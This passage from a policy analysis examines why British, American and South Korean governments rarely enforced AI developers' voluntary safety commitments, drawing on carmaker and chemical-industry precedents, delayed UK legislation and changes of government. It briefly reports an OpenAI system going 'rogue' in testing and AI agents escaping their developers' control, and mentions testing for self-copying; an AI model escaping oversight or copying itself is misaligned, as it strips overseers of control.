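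The critics are right that goodwill is an unreliable basis for oversight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so their reliance on goodwill is likely to grow. The supporters' case against a law is weaker than it appears, because a legal minimum would not stop companies from volunteering more. Banks must submit to inspection, and some still tell their supervisors things that no rule requires them to disclose. A minimum would also make it less risky for ministers to criticise a developer, since the developer could no longer respond by withdrawing all access.

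A British testing law might not have changed the outcome for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader law might have covered the models launched on 22 September, but the companies would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House.

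## Economic priorities and the laws that were put off

Ministers who lack a power over companies can still threaten to legislate for one. Voluntary agreements usually rely on this threat, because companies keep unwelcome promises partly to avoid rules they would like even less. When the AI commitments were new, the British and American governments both talked about following them with legislation. Britain then postponed its bill until work on it lapsed, and the Trump administration tried to stop American states from passing their own laws. Hopes of investment and growth probably explain much of this, although they explain the postponed bill better than they explain ministers' silence about particular companies.

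### How the threat of a law works

The prospect of a new law can work like a sanction, even though the law itself is not one. In an invented example, keeping a promise costs a developer £10 million, and a new law would cost it £100 million. If breaking the promise raises the chance of a law from 20% to 40%, the expected cost of breaking it is £20 million, so the developer does better to keep it.

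The threat of a law fails if the government has visibly lost interest. A breach that raises the chance of a law only from 2% to 4% has an expected cost of £2 million, much less than the cost of complying. The threat also fails if a law is coming anyway, since raising the chance from 90% to 95% adds only £5 million. It works only if companies believe that the government might legislate and that their own conduct will affect whether it does. Even then, a law would apply to the whole industry, so each company can hope that its competitors' good behaviour will satisfy the government.

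### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include many of ACEA's papers, and shows that the industry signed reluctantly. In 1997 the carmakers offered a cut of 9.5%, and the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, rejected it as "business as usual". It warned the carmakers that if the talks failed, the EU's legislators would divide up the reductions for them.

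On 18 February 1998 the Commission showed the companies its first ideas for a binding directive, including financial penalties and even sales bans. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 grams, the weakest target the Commission had said it could accept. In June the Commission declared that it would consider binding legislation if the negotiations failed (European Commission, 1998). Milor's archives give only the industry's side, and companies often portray themselves as victims of regulators. But these executives were writing privately to one another and had little reason to exaggerate their fear of a directive.

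The threat was less effective once the carmakers had signed. They reported their emissions as a single average for the whole association, partly because the German companies feared that individual figures would expose them as "black sheep". Officials were also reluctant to acknowledge the coming shortfall. Just Auto's *Belgium cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* quotes an unnamed Commission source who expected the carmakers to miss their target and described this as common knowledge inside the Commission, but "politically incorrect to say".

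New cars averaged roughly 154 grams in 2008, so the industry delivered about 70% of the promised reduction. According to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, the failure was clear by 2006 and prompted binding limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and made each manufacturer pay for exceeding its own target. Under the initial scale, a company 4 grams over its target owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for the fourth, a total of €140 per car. A company that sold a million cars would owe €140 million.

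The regulation's preamble is less critical of the industry than the campaigners were. It records "progress" towards 140 grams and justifies the law by the EU's more ambitious goal of 120 grams, which the industry was also going to miss. No carmaker paid anything for breaking the 1998 promise. The EU carried out its threat, but the law came 11 years after the promise and required payments only for emissions from 2012 onwards.

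### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry had much less to fear when it started the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Every chemical company's reputation had suffered from a few well-publicised disasters, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

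The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but did not specify how much waste it had to cut. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as AI developers later set and judged their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but had never done so for falling short.

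In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had made its members cleaner. They used a federal register to which factories must report their toxic emissions by law. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given sector would normally emit, and compared that with what each plant did emit:

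relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

A positive result means that a plant is dirtier than comparable ones. King and Lenox combined the plants' results into a score for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the score changed from year to year.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme brought no measurable extra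 improvement, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing.

King and Lenox contrast this with a similar programme for American nuclear power stations, which earlier research had found highly successful. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could pass their findings to a federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later tightened its rules. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the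 threat of regulation, and on impartial checks.

The AI commitments at first resembled the carmakers' agreement, more than Responsible Care, because governments brokered them and spoke openly of laws to come. They grew more like Responsible Care as those laws became less likely. But King and Lenox could measure the results of Responsible Care because a law already required factories to publish their emissions. AI had no comparable register, so Wang and colleagues had to score the White House signatories on what the companies chose to publish.

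### Labour's promise of binding rules

The British threat was quite specific at first. In February 2024, when Labour was still in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said it would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, by another law firm, Osborne Clarke, reports that Labour planned to write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make sure the companies kept them. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

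The language softened as soon as the party took office. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, promised a law within the next year. One of its main aims, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), was to require developers to submit frontier models for government testing before deployment. This would have given legal force to the promise that ministers believed they had obtained at Bletchley. In the written answer of 15 January 2025 about binding requirements, the government added that it would put the AI Safety Institute on a permanent footing (Parallel Parliament).

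Then the delays began:

| Date | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| Christmas 2024 | The expected publication date passed |
| February 2025 | The Guardian reported a delay until at least the summer |
| June 2025 | Kyle postponed it by at least another year, to make it a wider bill |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech did not mention an AI bill |
| September 2026 | The Guardian reported that work on it had lapsed |

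Kyle had also promised a public consultation. More than a year later, a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* that the consultation had never taken place and that the department had not given concrete answers to questions about it.

The government still left some room for legislation. In September 2026 it refused to back a private member's bill to ban the development of "superintelligent" AI, but said it was exploring targeted action (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later a spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

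The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sounded less interested. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a company that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A restriction on training in Britain would not replace developers' promises to test and report on their models, which they mostly train in other countries.

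Even before the delays, the bill had a weakness as a threat, because Labour had promised it unconditionally. ACEA's members could hope to avoid a directive by cutting emissions, but an AI developer that published its safety framework on time could hope only for milder terms in Labour's bill. Ministers could have changed this by announcing, for instance, that companies with a good record would face lighter duties. Instead, news of the first postponement came in the same month as the Seoul deadline, which several signatories missed, and developers could see that the bill was being delayed whether or not they had kept their promises.

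### Why the bill stalled

People in the Labour Party told the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, suspected the same. Jackson reports that the committee asked the science minister whether Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation had caused the delay. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of an American backlash.

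The dates support this only in part. The bill was already late when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and Vance did not attack European regulation in Paris until 11 February. Ministers may have started to hesitate after the American election in November, but Kyle promised a law within a year that same month. The Guardian's sources also disagreed about how far the work had got. One said that there were still "no hard proposals", while another said that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas. If the first source was right, American hostility may have given ministers a good reason not to finish a difficult job more than it caused the delay.

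The second source gave a different motive, saying ministers worried about making Britain a less attractive place to develop AI. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* similarly describes them as hesitant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology companies. That concern fits the government's policies at the time. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) notes that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had made growth his priority and repeatedly said it would depend partly on AI. His government gave data centres the status of critical national infrastructure and planned special zones where companies could build them faster. It also had to make up for British electricity prices, which Computing points out are among the highest in the world.

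The two motives are hard to separate, because most of the investors ministers hoped to attract were American and the administration in Washington was defending their interests. The economic case against the bill was also weaker than it appears from some figures. Jackson cites a report by Microsoft, which sells AI, that found a five-year delay in introducing AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Requiring developers to let a government institute test their models would not cause a delay that long.

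Kyle gave a more ordinary reason for the June postponement. He wanted a broader bill that covered copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Copyright was a real problem, since musicians, publishers and newspapers were campaigning against plans to let AI companies train on their work. But it does not explain why safety had to wait, because the original bill was narrow and Labour's large majority could have passed it separately.

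Political turmoil, the other reported cause, came too late to have caused the two postponements of 2025, though it may well have ended the remaining work on the bill. By May 2026 Starmer was facing what Jones called "undoubtedly his sternest political test yet". After he left office in July, his successor abolished the department responsible for the bill. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that parts of the department had still not been reassigned in September.

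Investment and relations with Washington are the most plausible reasons for the first delay, and copyright for the second. The evidence for the first explanation is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because Computing, City AM and Jackson all draw on the Guardian's anonymous Labour sources. Publicly, the department said only that it was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment".

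The delay also made it awkward to criticise developers. Kyle postponed the bill in June 2025, and on 24 June an MP asked whether he would discuss Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments with the company. A minister who agreed that Google had fallen short would have invited questions about why the government had just put off the law meant to deal with such cases. This gave the department a reason to avoid the subject whatever it thought of Google, though nobody has shown that this influenced the answer.

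### The American effort to override state laws

Biden's officials had described the White House commitments as a bridge to government action, but Congress never passed a law to follow them. The Trump administration then set out to reduce regulation. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025, advised agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. The plan also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The planned review made a deception case against a developer that had broken a public promise look less likely, at least until the agency began investigating AI companies in 2026.

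The plan still called for safety testing, with CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It evidently treated testing for dangerous capabilities as compatible with opposing rules that were expected to slow developers down.

The states were the more immediate threat to developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried again with an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with burdensome laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53, which makes the promised safety reports a legal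 duty, took effect in January 2026.

Supporters of these measures argued that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That is a reasonable argument for a single federal law, but a much worse one for removing the state laws first, as the House provision would have done. That would have left developers with their voluntary promises and little reason to expect anything stricter.

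Some developers saw voluntary cooperation as a possible substitute for state regulation. In March 2025, when the administration was preparing the plan, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government, including by giving it access to their models, in exchange for relief from state AI laws. ACEA had made a similar bargain in 1998, when it accepted a target to avoid a directive. The House provision, however, offered the relief without requiring anything in return, and it covered developers whether or not they had kept their White House promises.

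### Partnership agreements and the dates of the complaints

While the bill waited, the British government was signing agreements with the developers it would have regulated. The agreement with OpenAI, for example, covered possible investment in data centres and the use of its models in public services. Placed beside the complaints about missed commitments, the dates look suggestive:

| Date in 2025 | Agreement or investment | Complaint or official answer |
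|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Anthropic agrees to explore uses of AI in public services | |
| 19 February | | The Midas Project names companies that missed the Seoul deadline |
| 2 and 7 July | | The government answers questions about Google's compliance |
| 9 July | Google Cloud agrees to help modernise government technology and train civil servants | |
| 21 July | OpenAI agreement | |
| 29 August | | PauseAI UK publishes its letter about Google |
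| 16 September | Google announces £5 billion of investment in Britain | |
| 10 December | Google DeepMind agrees to work on science and public services | |

The closest pair came in July, when the department announced its agreement with Google's cloud business two days after one of its junior ministers had declined for the second time to say whether Google had complied. Officials must have been negotiating the agreement while their colleagues drafted the minister's answers, and a dispute over a late document would have been unwelcome.

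But the five agreements in the table were spread across 2025, and about two thirds of the days that year fall within 30 days of at least one of them. A complaint made on a random day would therefore probably have fallen within 30 days of an agreement even if the two were unrelated.

A better test is to compare how ministers treated companies with and without agreements. If ministers kept quiet because of the agreements, they should have been more willing to criticise developers that had none. Yet they were just as quiet about Zhipu and Mistral, neither of which appears in the table. Anthropic's agreement also explains little, since Anthropic received the Midas Project's best grade and ministers had less to criticise. Documents showing that officials toned down an answer about Google for the sake of a deal would be much stronger evidence, but none appear to be public.

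The agreements also had some value for safety. OpenAI's committed it to sharing more technical information with the AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind expanded its research with the institute in the same week as its own agreement. The government could reasonably expect such deals to get more from developers than a reprimand would. But each new deal also gave it more to lose by criticising the developer involved.

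### The refusal to sign in Paris

The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, which made it an obvious occasion to check who had produced them. The summit is better known for a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China but not the United States or Britain.

Vance made the American position fairly clear in his speech there, criticising "excessive regulation" and calling for an international approach that would encourage AI technology "rather than strangle it" (quoted in Jackson). A few days earlier, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) had described the new administration's approach as comparatively "brakes-off".

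Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The prime minister's office denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. Many observers were unconvinced, since Britain had hosted the first of these summits and was now one of the few participants to side with Washington.

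The two explanations are compatible, since a government could sincerely find the declaration weak and also be glad not to annoy the Americans. The declaration did say little about the severe risks that had been the subject of Bletchley and Seoul, and Britain signed other statements in Paris, including one on cybersecurity. But if British ministers thought that Paris was neglecting security, they had a particularly good reason to mention the companies that had arrived without the frameworks they had promised, because doing so would have supported the official reason for not signing. Their silence suggests that holding companies to the Seoul text was a low priority, though it does not prove that the official reason was false.

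Three days after the summit closed, Kyle warned at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. On the same day, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and announced the agreement with Anthropic. So ministers were still worried about dangerous AI. They were pursuing security and investment together, and the published promises of individual companies were not an obvious part of either.

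### Growth, safety and competition with China

British ministers have rarely described safety and growth as conflicting goals. The January 2025 answer stressed "how important safety and trust is to capture AI opportunities". In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament that seizing the economic opportunity "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". The reasoning is that businesses and public services will use AI more readily if they trust it, and will trust it more if someone competent has tested it.

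This is a sensible argument for funding the AI Security Institute, but it also supports enforcing the commitments, a conclusion ministers did not draw. If trust helps growth, a developer that promises a safety report and does not publish it on time damages trust that the whole industry benefits from. King and Lenox describe the same problem in the chemical industry, where the public judged all companies by the worst of them. By its own argument, the government had an economic reason to single out the companies that fell short.

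Ministers could answer that a company can cancel a data centre within months, while a loss of public confidence may take years to show. That would explain why a government under pressure to produce growth favoured investors, although ministers have not given this reason.

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He did not want the law to require independent testing before release, and he said no single country could pass such a law. He also described much of the race as great-power competition between the United States and China.

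Reynolds's warning about access could mean the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, or the ability of British businesses and public services to buy the finished ones. Officials feared that a new regulator might end the institute's early access, and that worry had kept Britain cautious since 2023. Losing the finished models would do far more economic damage, but it seems less likely. The EU has imposed legal duties on the same developers since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to sell models there. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

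Reynolds did not speak for everyone in government. According to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called in the same week for testing before release to become the norm, and the prime minister had just warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it.

One argument against regulating AI is that rules slow down the developers that obey them while Chinese rivals catch up. This argument gained influence in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and it recurs throughout the American plan of that July. It is a serious objection to a law that would delay releases for months, but a much weaker one to asking a company for a document it has already promised, since writing a model card takes a small part of the effort needed to build a model.

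Neither the British nor the American government appears to have publicly pointed out that Zhipu, a Chinese signatory, had no safety framework. Competition with China gave them no reason to hold back, since criticizing Zhipu would not have slowed any American or British developer and would have suited a government that wanted to show Chinese AI companies as less trustworthy.

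## Changes of government

By 10 February 2025, when the Seoul safety frameworks were due, all three leaders whose governments had obtained the commitments had lost power. Rishi Sunak had lost an election, Joe Biden had left office three weeks earlier, and South Korea's parliament had impeached and suspended President Yoon Suk Yeol. The loss of these sponsors may have helped companies escape criticism, but it does not seem to be the main reason they did. If it were, the governments that made the deals should have been stricter than their successors, and there is little sign that they were, although Sunak had hardly any time to be.

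### Biden's follow-up

The Biden administration offers the best test because it had 18 months to hold companies to the White House commitments. It spent much of that time adding to them. In September 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened the second group of signatories, according to the White House. Biden signed his executive order on AI the following month. A year after the first signing, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) welcomed Apple as a signatory and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The progress it reported was by federal agencies, which had completed on schedule everything the order required within 270 days.

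That July the White House also responded to a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokeswoman, said that leading companies had made commitments on independent testing and transparency, which Biden "expects they will meet", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. In her statement, she did not say whether OpenAI had met them. OpenAI could probably have argued that it had, since the commitments require companies to red-team their models but set no minimum time for it. An article on the episode in the Sun Journal quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, as saying that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies.

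Other gaps were easier to see. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty did not cover flaws in its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, though often weakly.

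Biden's White House is not known to have publicly named a company for falling short or reported on the signatories' progress as a group. Journalists and nonprofits tried to collect that information instead. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon in December 2024 to request a statement on the company's progress, as part of a study of all the signatories. It asked for the statement before 16 January, four days before Biden left office.

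Officials may have pressed companies privately. They also had other sources of information by then, including mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act and the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden's team seems to have treated the commitments as a step towards firmer arrangements, and to have worked on those rather than on checking whether companies kept their original promises.

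### The commitments under Trump

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. He could not revoke the commitments in the same way, because they were the companies' own promises rather than a president's instructions to federal agencies. He could at most have told the companies that his government no longer expected them to comply, and he does not appear to have done so. On 23 January 2025 he ordered a review of actions agencies had taken under Biden's order, but the commitments predated that order and did not depend on it.

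Companies therefore had to decide for themselves what the promises were still worth. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 signatories after the November 2024 election whether they would stick to them:

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Said the commitments still stood | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| Answered in general terms | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
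| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No response reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

A company that gave a vague answer was not necessarily planning to abandon its promises. OpenAI pointed to posts in which its chief executive had congratulated Trump, and it may simply have wanted a good start with the new president. Biden's White House did not respond to FedScoop. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted "less federal pressure" on companies under Trump. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in many of the same areas anyway.

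In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A month earlier OpenAI had reported on its progress, but only on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris summit was the occasion for that report, whereas the White House commitments had no follow-up meeting where companies might have to account for their progress.

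It is unclear whether any federal office was responsible for the commitments after January 2025. Biden had never assigned an agency to check them, so Trump had no such office to close. The most natural candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, which already had testing agreements with two of the signatories. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

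CAISI remained within the same agency. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Lutnick also wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Neither task involved checking whether companies had kept their 2023 promises. The new name dropped the word "safety", but CAISI continued to test models for security risks.

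The Trump administration is not known to have commented publicly on Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro or xAI's missing one for Grok 4. But when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, an official said that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two months later, leading developers signed a new pledge at the White House. A president can take credit for a new pledge but gets little credit for checking whether companies kept one they made to a predecessor.

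### Three British prime ministers

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and it became responsible for the summit commitments and the AI Safety Institute. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the department's secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the government was turning an existing taskforce into the more permanent institute (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

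The government that obtained the Seoul commitments had much less time to follow them up. Sunak announced them on 21 May 2024, called a general election the next day and lost it on 4 July. His ministers therefore had about six weeks, nearly all of it during the campaign.

Keir Starmer's Labour government came to power promising to be stricter with AI developers than the Conservatives. It supported the commitments, at least in public. It told MPs that it expected signatories to keep them and proposed to build on them with binding rules.

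A change of minister cannot explain the government's silence in 2025 either. Peter Kyle was technology secretary from July 2024 until early September 2025. In that period, the deadline for safety frameworks passed, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and Kyle's junior minister answered the questions about Google.

Kyle's (2025) letter to Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, may have been his best opportunity to mention the missing frameworks. He wrote it on 24 February 2025, two weeks after the deadline, to explain why "Security" had replaced "Safety" in AISI's name. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still took seriously the possibility that models themselves, not only their users, might become dangerous.

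The Seoul commitments were no less relevant under the new focus, because the safety frameworks concern severe risks of this kind. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Mistral and Zhipu have both released open models, whose weights anyone can download, so AISI could test those without the companies' help. Kyle did not mention that either company had missed the deadline. The letter was about a name and did not have to cover missed deadlines, but Onwurah was one of the MPs most likely to want to know about them.

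In May 2026, two months before Starmer left office, his government was still avoiding the question of whether voluntary promises were enough. An MP asked whether relying on them through AISI was insufficient. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began by pointing to existing regulation of AI "at the point of use" and to new powers to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Neither lets officials obtain a missing safety report or an unreleased model.

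Andy Burnham then abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, moved AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and announced a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. In September ministers gave more detail, which Koopman reported:

| Responsibility | New home |
|---|---|
| AISI and use of AI in the civil service | Prime minister's office and Cabinet Office |
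| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Business department |
| Cyber security and oversight of the tech sector | Culture department |
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance |

The Cabinet Office did not specify who would inherit the Seoul commitments. They probably moved with AISI, but someone asking about a missing framework could have written to any of the three departments. Ball notes that Burnham scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme in his first week, so he was willing to end inherited policies openly, but he does not appear to have ended the commitments.

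Narayan remained AI minister, now attending Cabinet and working across two departments. In a statement on 7 September, Narayan traced AISI back to "the commitments made at Bletchley Park in 2023" but did not mention Seoul, even though the statement concerned agents that had escaped their developers' control. Three days earlier, Onwurah had asked in a House of Commons letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and had requested a reply by 18 September. No public answer is known.

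Later that month Narayan (2026) gave Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, a more general answer about regulation, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That left a law possible but did not show what the government thought of the promises it had already received.

### South Korea's change of president

South Korea's political crisis began before the Seoul deadline. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. When the safety frameworks were due, the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president and had more urgent work than reviewing the wording of Samsung's document. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung won the June election.

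The science ministry had been involved in the summit from the start and kept responsibility for AI policy throughout. Yoo Sang-im, its minister in February 2025, had taken office the previous August. Under Lee the ministry became more powerful, because the government made Yoo's successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister in October 2025. The ministry also had to carry out the new AI Basic Act.

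The crisis is a reasonable explanation for the silence in early 2025, but a weaker one after Lee took office. By then the government was stable, the ministry had been strengthened, and Samsung, a South Korean signatory, had a document that did not clearly meet the commitment. The ministry may have considered the Basic Act more important than a voluntary promise from 2024, or it may have spoken to Samsung privately.

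### Responses before and after the handovers

The main shortfalls can be matched with the government in office at the time. "None known" does not rule out private complaints or public remarks that attracted no attention.

| Shortfall | Government | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024: most leading developers had not given the British institute early access | Sunak | The agreements "speak for themselves" |
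| Summer 2024: reports of rushed tests at OpenAI | Biden | The president "expects they will meet" the commitments |
| July 2024: rewards for finding flaws excluded flaws in models | Biden | None known |
| February 2025: several signatories had no safety framework | Starmer | Added new signatories to its list; named no absentees |
| February 2025: Samsung's framework covered only AI on devices | Choi (acting) | None known |
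| March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card | Starmer | Expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" |
| March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card | Trump | None known |
| July 2025: Grok 4 had no model card | Trump | None known; a defence contract followed within a week |
| September 2026: Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test | Burnham | AISI continued to work with Anthropic |

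Not every entry in the table is a breach, but a strict government could have criticised any of these companies without claiming that it had violated the wording of its commitments.

Governments that brokered commitments were no stricter than those that inherited them. Biden's spokeswoman and Starmer's minister gave almost the same answer a year apart, although Biden had obtained the White House commitments himself and Starmer had inherited the Seoul commitments from a rival party. Both expected companies to keep their word but did not assess whether the company in question had.

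The comparison has a serious weakness, because the clearest breaches came after Biden and Sunak had left office. They faced loose bounty schemes, hurried tests and disputed assurances about access, but never a signatory that had missed a fixed date. They might have criticised Mistral or Zhipu in February 2025, though nothing they did about the earlier cases suggests they would have. The table also omits private pressure, which a government might be more willing to apply to a company whose promise it had obtained.

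A new government might, however, be more willing to expose shortfalls than the one that brokered the commitments. A minister who has announced a "landmark agreement" will be embarrassed if the companies ignore it, and so may prefer not to look for failures. A successor from another party can blame the previous government for accepting weak promises. Labour and Trump both had this opportunity, but neither is known to have used it against a particular company. They may have had little to gain, because they wanted good relations with the same developers.

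Later governments could be tough with developers when they cared about the issue. In June 2026 Trump's administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on security grounds. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Models had become more capable since Biden's time, so the two presidents faced different risks, but the request came from an administration that had not obtained the White House commitments.

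### What the successors lacked

Turnover made following up harder. Some of the companies' promises, such as the early access that Sunak believed he had secured in Downing Street, never appeared in the published texts. A later minister who wanted to enforce that understanding would have had to ask officials exactly what the companies had said. In Washington, Zients and Raimondo left with Biden, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, resigned in February 2025. Turnover matters less for the Seoul frameworks, since any official could read the promise and its deadline on the government's website.

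Trump and Starmer also broke no obligation by leaving shortfalls alone, because no government had promised to check whether companies tested and reported as they had said they would. A legal order depends less on who is in office. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Facebook, for example, dated from Barack Obama's presidency, and the company paid a penalty for violating it under Trump.

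## What governments did act on in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. A year earlier it had made no known comment on Google's late model card or xAI's missing one. Any explanation of that silence should also account for the administration's actions in 2026. The administration is not known to have cited a broken White House or Seoul commitment in any of these cases. Britain was also alarmed in 2026, by AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, but it responded mainly with plans and requests.

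### An order for voluntary testing

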